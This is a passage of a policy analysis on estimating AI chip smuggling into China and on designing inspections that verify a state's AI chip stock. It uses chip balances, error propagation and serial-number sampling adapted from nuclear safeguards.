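Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but Grunewald points out that it hasn't said how many it found there. In October 2026, Huang said, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal*, 2026). Read literally, that covers only chips in use, not any still in boxes. In her opening statement at the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren called Huang's claim a lie and said that some of the chips had reportedly turned up in Chinese data centres, but she gave no quantities (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

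By then Huang was more cautious. He still told senators that the team Nvidia sent to Malaysia had found no evidence of diversion. But in his prepared remarks he acknowledged the new reports and said Nvidia would keep investigating, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia wants to ‘get to the bottom’*.

Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company hired an American law firm in November 2026 to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors. A census is the right kind of evidence, but Megaspeed did not disclose how many chips it owns or which models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. To settle the question, an independent party would have to match the chips' serial numbers to the records of Nvidia and the server makers, because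 a total of 136,000 could include later purchases.

Governments have not settled whether Megaspeed diverted chips, either. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. The two departments described the investigation in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 but disclosed no charges against Megaspeed, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. A week later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so they now need a licence for any goods covered by US export rules and will probably not get one. The rule that listed them, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), refers to a "significant risk" of diversion but contains no finding that any took place.

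Malaysia's trade ministry is investigating whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary sent any of the imported hardware abroad, which would belong in the "exports" line of the balance. The prime minister has said there is no evidence that it did. Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips since July 2025, so legal exports since then should have left a record, but earlier ones may be harder to trace.

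The gap of 50,000 chips is therefore still unexplained, and nobody has shown publicly whether the chips are in a warehouse in Malaysia or a data centre in China. An inspector would have good reason to demand the serial numbers but could not yet accuse anyone of hiding chips.

### The Supermicro indictment

The largest case that has reached prosecutors involves the server maker Supermicro. In March 2026, the US government charged a co-founder of the company, a sales executive and a contractor. According to the indictment, as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, about $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a company in Southeast Asia, and $510 million worth of them went on to China.

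Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, with the computing power of 141,000 H100s. The indictment's $510 million figure is for servers that reached China in April and May 2025, and at the same price it would be only about 16,000 chips. But the indictment also alleges that most of the servers the company ordered went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers went there.

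Electricity offers a rough check on the larger figure. Grunewald writes that the buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm and that running all the servers would take more than 100 megawatts, while Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. The firm would have needed a large share of the country's capacity, so it seems unlikely that it was using all the servers there, though this doesn't show where they went.

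Grunewald and Tom's Hardware, both writing in November 2026, report charges but no verdict. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived people who came to audit the servers. If so, treaty inspectors would need to read each chip's identity electronically, rather than rely on counting servers and reading their labels.

Diverted chips also don't always reach China. In a separate case, Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers, of which 74 reached China. An estimate that counted all 130 would overstate the number that arrived by about three quarters.

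### Estimating from the chips that left lawful channels

Epoch AI uses cases like these to estimate how much AI computing power was smuggled into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, such as those in Megaspeed's data centres.

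The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from allegations of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, so nearly 90% of the total comes from two unproven cases. The calculation then adjusts for allegations that are false or exaggerated and for smuggling that nobody has found:

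smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that is accurate ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of smuggled chips that investigators or journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25%, with a 90% range from 10 to 80%, though a footnote in the same report gives 10 to 60%. The median is partly based on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. That argument is sensible, but the rates for tax evasion and fraud may not apply to chip smuggling, and nobody has measured the rate for chips.

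A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose half of the missing Megaspeed chips and three quarters of the Supermicro ones reached China, the middle of the range Epoch AI assumes for each. Adding the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which reduces this to 153,000. The total then depends only on the detection rate:

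| Detection rate | Smuggled H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing the detection rate alone reproduces almost all of that range. Lowering the rate from 25% to 10% adds about 920,000, while raising it from 25% to 80% removes only about 420,000.

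The formula also multiplies the effect of each large case. The simplified estimate of 610,000 H100-equivalents would fall to about 430,000 if the census showed that Megaspeed still had every chip, and rise to about 790,000 if all 50,000 missing chips turned out to be in China. A dispute over 111,000 H100-equivalents would therefore change the estimate by some 360,000. This seems excessive, because the formula assumes that a scheme involving 50,000 chips is as easy to miss as one involving 60. If investigators tend to find the largest schemes first, the undetected ones are probably smaller, and dividing everything by 25% overstates the total.

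The 2024–2025 list may still omit large schemes. Grunewald cites a report by The Information that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. The report relied on two unnamed people, and its figure may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. If the figure is right and mostly separate from those purchases, it would exceed the total for all the cases on Epoch AI's list, which is about 157,000 chips.

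Trade records have revealed far less. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 400 chips at Megaspeed's average price. C4ADS was looking for examples and did not try to estimate a total, but the small number suggests that an inspector couldn't rely on shipping records to find most smuggled chips.

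### Estimating from sales inside China

The second calculation starts at the other end of the trade, with the people who sell the chips in China. Reselling them there is not illegal, so sellers can advertise and reporters can interview them. Epoch AI estimates:

smuggled chips = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that passes through sellers

The estimate for 2024 assumes that 38 to 150 sellers each handle between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, while Chinese companies arrange the rest themselves. For example, 75 sellers averaging 1,600 chips each would handle 120,000 in a year, which implies about 146,000 smuggled chips overall.

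The estimate is weakest on the number of chips per seller, where the top of the range is about sixty times the bottom. Even that range was too narrow for 2025. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China illegally in about three months, and that one seller handled about $400 million of them, so Epoch AI allowed for larger sellers during that period. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

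In theory the two calculations should agree, because every smuggled chip must leave a lawful channel and then reach a user in China. The medians of 530,000 and 700,000 are close for estimates this rough. Epoch AI takes a weighted average of random draws from each, giving more weight to the first, and this averaging narrows the range.

The combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is valid only if the errors in the two sets of evidence are independent, and they are partly linked. Five cases appear in both sets, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may also be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger than this range.

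### Three estimates that share evidence

Two earlier estimates are in the same region. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk took that figure and added its own simulation for 2025. In the table, the ranges are 90% ranges:

| Period and unit | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
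|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total through 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI's total is about 23% higher than the combined CNAS and ChinaTalk figure in number of chips, but 47% higher in H100-equivalents, mainly because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

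ChinaTalk also counts all 140,000 chips from 2024 as H100s, but the CNAS figure includes older, weaker A100s, and Epoch AI converts it to 103,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk appears to get its overall range by adding the low ends for the two years and, separately, the high ends, which is right only if the errors always go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range should be narrower.

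The similarity of the three estimates is weak evidence that any of them is correct, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS estimate. Epoch AI based its assumptions about sellers largely on the CNAS model, and it thanks Grunewald, who co-wrote that model, and ChinaTalk's analyst for their feedback. All three estimates rely on many of the same news reports, so an error in one report could affect them all.

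Smuggling estimates can also change quickly without any change in the number of chips smuggled. When the Supermicro indictment became public, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers could be advertising chips they don't yet have, or the same chips more than once. The figure is still useful because it doesn't depend on anyone having caught a smuggler.

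A later estimate is much higher. In November 2026 the consultancy SemiAnalysis said that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware divides this total by the power rating of one chip to get 1.5 million chips if all of them were B200s, or 2.1 million if they were H200s. The count would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts also includes the rest of each server and its cooling. SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count, and its estimate may include most of 2026, so it doesn't directly contradict Epoch AI's.

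For inspectors checking China's declaration, the width of these ranges matters more than the choice of median. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, compared with 175,000 for China's legal imports. The estimate would give inspectors a strong reason to doubt a declaration of no smuggled chips, but if China declared 300,000 H100-equivalents of them, inspectors could not use it to show that another 300,000 were missing.

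### Checking where a chip is after its sale

Most of this uncertainty exists because nobody has to report where a chip is once the buyer has it. CNAS recommends that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. The Commerce Department could then require owners outside the United States to provide this proof regularly as a condition of importing more chips.

A delay-based check measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server at a known location sends it an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and this one has to go there and back, so:

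greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip in Johor replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 kilometres of the server and can't be in China. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Slow networks can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A quick reply is therefore good evidence of a chip's location as long as the chip's key is secret, while a slow one proves very little. The server has to be fairly close to the chip, so the system would need trusted servers in many places.

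If all of Megaspeed's chips had had this feature, Nvidia could have queried the 136,000 chips and listed the serial numbers of those that didn't respond. The chips in unopened boxes would have been on that list, because a chip can't respond without power and a network connection. Inspectors would still have had to visit the warehouses, but they would have known which serial numbers to look for and could have crossed off each one they found.

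The Chip Security Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would require tracking technology in chips. *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British research institute BISI, says that Congress "approved" the Act on 26 March 2026, but this may refer to a vote before final passage. In the December hearing transcribed by Hendrix, Warren said that restrictions on chip sales to China had failed to get into the previous year's defence bill, and that lawmakers were still working to pass such bills. She didn't name the Act, but her account suggests it was probably not yet law.

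## A worked chip balance for one state

Estimates of production, trade and smuggling each cover one entry in a state's chip balance, and each has its own error. Inspectors have to combine those errors to tell whether a gap in the balance is larger than the errors would explain. The state below and all its numbers are invented. It had almost no AI chips when its records began, so its opening stock is counted as zero. Each error given is one standard deviation.

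| Entry | Chips | Error | Error in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made at home | 800,000 | 15% | 120,000 |
| Imported | 1,200,000 | 3% | 36,000 |
| Exported | 100,000 | 3% | 3,000 |
| Scrapped | 150,000 | 20% | 30,000 |
| Verified stock | 1,600,000 | 0.5% | 8,000 |

The first four entries predict a stock of 1,750,000 chips. Inspectors have verified 1,600,000, so 150,000 are unaccounted for.

The error sizes are guesses, but real estimates suggest they are reasonable. ChinaTalk's range for the capacity of Chinese-made chips implies a standard deviation of about 18%, so 15% for home production is slightly optimistic. Its range for China's legal imports implies about 12%, so the 3% used here depends on vendors having opened their invoices to inspectors. The 20% for scrapped chips reflects poor records. For comparison, the IAEA expects 25% uncertainty at separate stores of nuclear waste.

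If the errors are independent, their squares add up. In thousands of chips:

σ = √(120² + 36² + 3² + 30² + 8²) ≈ 129

Inspectors can then use the same thresholds as at a nuclear plant, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection. The alarm level is 1.645 × 129,000, or about 212,000 chips. The detectable loss is 3.29 × 129,000, or about 425,000 chips, which is nearly a quarter of what the state should have.

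The gap of 150,000 chips doesn't trigger the alarm, because error alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The state could still have hidden chips, because the alarm would go off only about 31% of the time if it had hidden 150,000.

Inspectors should also worry if they find too many chips. A stock of 1,900,000 would exceed the recorded stock by 150,000, and the extra chips might be smuggled or come from an unrecorded factory. A state could also hide 100,000 legal chips and register 100,000 smuggled ones in their place without changing the balance. To test for both shortages and surpluses with an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, inspectors would need an alarm level of 1.96σ, or about 253,000 chips in either direction.

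### Which records to improve first

Home production accounts for about 86% of the variance. If every other entry were exact, sigma would fall only from 129,000 to 120,000, so inspectors should improve the production estimate first. The next table shows improvements added cumulatively, one at a time.

| Improvement | Sigma | Alarm level | Detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 129,000 | 212,000 | 425,000 |
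| Home production error cut from 15% to 1% | 48,000 | 79,000 | 159,000 |
| Scrapping error cut from 20% to 1% | 38,000 | 62,000 | 125,000 |
| Import error cut from 3% to 0.5% | 13,000 | 22,000 | 44,000 |

After the first improvement, the same gap of 150,000 is well above the alarm level. Error alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand balances. The gap would raise an alarm at any production error below about 9.7%, so inspectors don't need to get the error down to 1%.

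However, better records would probably change the production estimate as well as its error. If the factory's test results showed that the state had made 700,000 chips instead of 800,000, the gap would shrink to 50,000, which would not raise an alarm. The gap of 150,000 raises an alarm only if the better records confirm the original estimate.

Detecting 10,000 missing chips is much harder. Sigma would have to be about 3,000 chips, or 0.15% of the two million the state made or imported. The lowest expected uncertainty on the IAEA's list is 0.2%, for uranium enrichment plants. The stock count would also have to be more accurate. Its 0.5% error is 8,000 chips, so even if all the other records were perfect, the smallest detectable loss would be about 26,000 chips.

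### Errors that repeat every year

The error on total home production depends on whether the yearly errors are independent. Suppose the state made 200,000 chips a year for four years, and each yearly estimate has an error of 15%, or 30,000 chips. If the errors are independent, the error on the total is 30,000 × √4, or 60,000 chips. If inspectors assume the same wrong yield every year, the errors add up to 30,000 × 4, or 120,000 chips, as in the first table.

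If the errors were independent, sigma for the whole balance would be about 77,000 and the alarm level about 126,000, so the gap of 150,000 would raise an alarm. Two inspectors with the same yearly estimates could therefore reach opposite decisions if they disagreed about whether the errors repeat. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) argues that, for this reason, nuclear inspectors must estimate random and systematic errors separately.

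It is safer to assume that yield errors repeat, because analysts tend to use the same defect model from year to year. The problem also grows over time. After ten years at the same rate, the state would have made two million chips. A repeated 15% error would amount to 300,000 chips, compared with about 95,000 if the errors were independent.

A yield estimate can also be wrong in a known direction. Patel and colleagues used conservative yields to forecast Huawei's output, and thought SMIC would very likely exceed them. Conservative yields suit a forecast, but an inspector who used them would understate production every year. If the invented state had made 880,000 chips instead of 800,000, it could hide the extra 80,000 without adding to the gap. Inspectors should therefore use their best estimate of the yield and reflect their caution in the margin of error.

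Entries can also share errors. Suppose inspectors use the same assumption about memory per chip to convert both home production and imports into chips. If the assumption is wrong, both figures will be too high or both too low, and their combined error is 156,000 instead of the 125,000 that independent errors would give. Sigma for the balance rises from 129,000 to about 159,000, and the detectable loss rises to about 523,000.

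An error shared by two stock counts can make losses easier to detect. Suppose that in the following year the state makes 300,000 chips, imports 400,000 and scraps 100,000, with errors of 1%, 0.5% and 1%. Its stock should grow from 1,600,000 to 2,200,000. If inspectors count the opening and closing stocks in the same way and miss the same share of chips each time, most of the counting error cancels, as in the formula that Sandia National Laboratories use for nuclear inventories. Inspectors could then detect a loss of about 16,000 chips over the year, compared with 46,000 if the two counting errors were independent.

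The second balance is much more sensitive than the first, but it covers only one year. A chip the state hid before the first count is missing from both the opening and closing stock, so later balances will never reveal it.

Inspectors may also underestimate the size of the errors. Bonner and colleagues report that measurements of nuclear material often vary more than a step-by-step analysis of the instrument predicts, a difference they call "dark uncertainty". If the real sigma for the invented state were 50% larger than inspectors thought, their false-alarm rate would be about 14% instead of 5%, and they would detect a loss of 425,000 chips only 86% of the time.

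Nuclear inspectors estimate measurement error by measuring items that the operator has also measured and comparing the results. Chip analysts can occasionally make a similar comparison when a company publishes an actual count. Amazon's count of its Trainium2 chips, for example, showed that Epoch AI had overestimated the number. A few dozen more comparisons like this would give inspectors a better basis for their error estimates than judgement.

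### Asking to see chips by serial number

With serial numbers, inspectors can check individual chips instead of estimating totals. Suppose foreign vendors sold the invented state 100,000 chips of one type and 1,000 of them, or 1%, are missing. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the vendors' sales list and ask the state to produce each chip. By the formula that Baker uses, the number they need for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

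*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.01) ≈ 300

The formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary because it assumes inspectors could pick the same chip twice. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* examined the IAEA's own approximation and found that an exact calculation would reduce the sample by at most three items. Accepting a lower chance of detection reduces it far more. The IAEA's "high" verification level, a 90% chance of detection, would require about 230 chips, while its "medium" level, 50%, would require only 69.

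The sample has to come from the seller's list, because sampling the state's own declaration would test only its correctness.

A state that knows inspectors have the whole sales list probably won't leave serial numbers off its declaration, since a computer could find the missing ones in seconds. It is more likely to declare the hidden chips at a false address, where inspectors would have to go to find them missing. Inspectors also need to stop the state from fetching a chip from its secret site after they ask to see it. A procedure used at nuclear fuel plants could help. The operator files its data in a "mailbox" before learning when inspectors will come. A state could file the location of every chip in the same way, and inspectors could then visit a sample of the chips at short notice.

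Inspectors must also recognize any fakes in the sample. The IAEA distinguishes the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying it as defective. If the state puts copied labels on other chips and inspectors notice only half the time, the sample has to double to about 600. Reading each chip's identity electronically would be cheaper than doubling the sample, provided the state couldn't also copy the electronic identity.

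For chips made domestically, inspectors would first have to check the seller's list against the factory's output, because the seller is under the state's authority.

### What to do with the first missing chip

The IAEA calculates a follow-up sample when the first one turns up a defect, and chip inspectors would need to do the same. If three of the first 300 chips are missing, the total number missing could be from about 200 to 2,900 out of 100,000. If inspectors draw 3,000 more and 30 of those are missing, the second sample narrows the range to about 700 to 1,400.

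Inspectors also need to estimate how many chips honest owners lose. Suppose honest owners lose 0.5%, and inspectors want to detect a state that has hidden another 1%. To distinguish 0.5% missing from 1.5%, with about a 5% chance of error either way, they need to sample roughly 1,000 chips, which is only 1% of the list. If honest owners never lost a chip, a sample of 300 would be enough.

Chips of unequal power cause a different problem. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that the IAEA's usual formula assumes every item in a group holds the same amount of material, which is rarely quite true. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* models an operator who exploits this variation to obtain a significant quantity by emptying as few items as possible. A state hiding chips would likewise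 choose its most powerful ones.

Suppose a list of 100,000 chips contains 90,000 H20s, at 0.15 H100-equivalents each, and 10,000 Blackwells, at 2.5 each. Inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting 1,000 missing H100-equivalents. Using the average of 0.385 per chip, they expect about 2,600 missing chips and draw a sample of 114. But the state could hide 1,000 H100-equivalents by hiding only 400 Blackwells, and the sample has only about a 37% chance of including at least one of them. If inspectors sample the Blackwells separately, checking 74 gives them a 95% chance.

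A state could also understate every chip's speed slightly instead of hiding a few chips. If it declares its chips as 5% slower than they are, an inspector who tests each chip and ignores differences below 10% will usually find nothing wrong. Adding up the differences would reveal the pattern. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* makes this argument for nuclear material, where a test on the combined difference for a group of items detects small, widespread falsifications better than item-by-item tests do.

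### How many missing chips should count as significant

The sample sizes and error limits above depend on how many missing chips inspectors want to detect. The IAEA bases its significant quantities on the amount needed for a bomb. A figure for chips could come from the number needed for a banned training run:

chips = operations in the run ÷ (operations per chip per year × years available)

At half its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²² operations a year. Koopmanschap and Barten list the sizes of training run that four proposals would prohibit, which give these numbers of chips:

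| Training limit, in operations | Proposed by | H100s to reach it in a year | H100s to reach it in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 32 | 130 |
| 10²⁵ | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 320 | 1,300 |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 32,000 | 130,000 |

The calculation ignores networking and breakdowns, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher. It also shows that the longer inspectors take to notice missing chips, the smaller the stocks they have to look for. If they take a year, the state has a year to use the chips, so it needs fewer of them.

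Some proposals limit computing speed directly. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10¹⁷ operations per second (about 100 H100s) and ban systems above 10¹⁹ (about 10,000 H100s). Aguirre's limits are 10¹⁸ (about 1,000 H100s) and 10²⁰ (about 100,000 H100s). These H100 equivalents assume that the limits refer to 16-bit operations. The lowest limit in the eight proposals is 16 H100s, above which the MIRI draft requires a set of chips to be registered.

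Another approach is to choose the size at which other methods stop working. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. If someone is actively hiding data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

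The choice leads to very different inspections for the invented state. The next table treats every chip as one H100 and assumes that inspectors have the serial numbers of all two million chips the state made or imported, and that honest owners have lost none.

| Missing chips to detect | Sigma the balance would need | Chips to sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 598 |
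| 1,000 | 300 | about 6,000 |
| 100 | 30 | about 59,000 |
| 16 | 5 | about 341,000 |

A balance of totals with an overall error of 1.5% might realistically detect the shortfall in the first row. Sampling could detect the one in the third row fairly easily. To find 16 missing chips, inspectors would have to check about a sixth of the chips the state had acquired, so they might as well check them all.

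A significant quantity of 10,000 might be a reasonable compromise under a limit of 10²⁷ operations, because 10,000 H100s would take more than three years to finish such a run. It would be far too high under the MIRI draft, since the same chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day. Negotiators should therefore settle the training limit before the significant quantity. They would also have to revise both because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities. If the stock of chips doubled while the significant quantity halved, a balance would have to be four times as precise, relative to the stock, to give the same assurance.

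### Is a count within 5% good enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a simpler deal in which the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches some level of capability. Inspectors can watch chips being destroyed much more easily than they can check what working chips compute. Each side would still need to know roughly how many chips the other has. Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate this to within 5% without much difficulty, partly because he expects ordinary records to exist until fairly late, when states might start deliberately hiding things. He thinks 5% is accurate enough for a minimal version of the deal.

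One respondent thought 5% was plausible but hard to be confident about, because SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg disagreed by about 50% on Huawei's output for 2025. The respondent doubted that intelligence agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. Each government might also reasonably distrust production records supplied by the other side's companies.

Other published figures support that doubt. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates, although SemiAnalysis projected slightly more than 800,000. Even allowing for different treatment of the TSMC dies, the published estimates differ by far more than 5%.

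The invented state gives a rough idea of what 5% would require. Its standard deviation of 129,000 is about 7.4% of the predicted stock. If "within 5%" means one standard deviation, inspectors would have to cut the error on home production from 15% to about 9%. If it means a 90% interval, they would have to cut the error to about 3%. Reaching 9% seems achievable with some access to factory records, but reaching 3% would probably require yield tests at the factory. Greenblatt's figure is easier to believe for a state that imports nearly all its chips from a few vendors.

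The second point in the reply was that a small miscount matters more when the cut is deep. If a state hides a share *m* of its chips and destroys a fraction *c* of the rest, the share it keeps is:

share kept = *m* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*)

With 5% of the chips hidden:

| Agreed cut | Should remain | Actually remains | Excess over the agreed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 81% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
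| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 45% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 495% |

The reply estimated that a 90% cut would leave the state with 15% of its chips, 50% more than intended. That is slightly too high, because the state would keep 10% of its declared stock, which is smaller than its full stock, but the argument is right. Greenblatt's 5% would be good enough for a cut of 20% or even 50%. After a 90% cut, though, hidden chips would make up about a third of what the state had left, so an agreement could start with a shallow cut and make deeper ones only as the count improved.

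### Records, recounts and inspections after an alarm

The agreement should set its alarm level before anyone calculates a gap, as the IAEA does for its statistical tests. It should also specify what happens after an alarm. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately exclude the response to a violation from their analysis, and the IAEA's procedures are a better guide to the steps between an alarm and an accusation.

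Inspectors would begin with the records. At a nuclear plant, they compare the accounts with the operating records and the state's reports, then update the book inventory. The IAEA also tries to match every shipment with a receipt, and writes to states twice a year about the ones it can't match. Suppose the invented state's figure for home production is now accurate to 1%. The alarm level is then 79,000 chips, and the gap of 150,000 exceeds it. The review finds 30,000 imported chips still in transit and another 25,000 that two companies both reported, which reduces the gap to 95,000.

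Inspectors then recount the chips at the declared sites, including those in repair shops and unopened crates, and find 20,000 that the first count missed. That leaves 75,000 unaccounted for, just below the original alarm level, and the state would like the inquiry to end there.

The remaining gap of 75,000 chips should still raise an alarm, because the review has also made the records more accurate. If the error on imports is now 1% instead of 3%, sigma falls to about 34,000 and the alarm level to about 56,000. The review may also be biased, since everyone involved is looking for reasons to shrink the gap. Inspectors should search just as hard for mistakes that would enlarge it, such as declared exports that never left the state. IAEA rules require each correction to identify the entry it changes. The same rule for chips would make it harder for a state to add vague adjustments until the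 alarm stopped.

Scrapping accounts for more than three quarters of the remaining variance, so inspectors should ask recyclers for serial numbers before visiting more data centres. If the recyclers have none, inspectors can sample the sales list and ask the state to show that each sampled chip is in place, exported or destroyed. With 75,000 chips missing out of two million, about 80 requests would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The sales record for that chip would show which company bought it, and inspectors could start with that company's buildings.

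If the buyer can't explain where the chip went, inspectors need access to places the state hasn't declared. Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections among their methods for finding chips. North Korea refused the IAEA's special inspection in 1993, so a chip agreement should set a deadline for access and specify the consequences of missing it. While inspectors wait, the 75,000 H100s could already be running, and at half their peak speed they would finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about five months.
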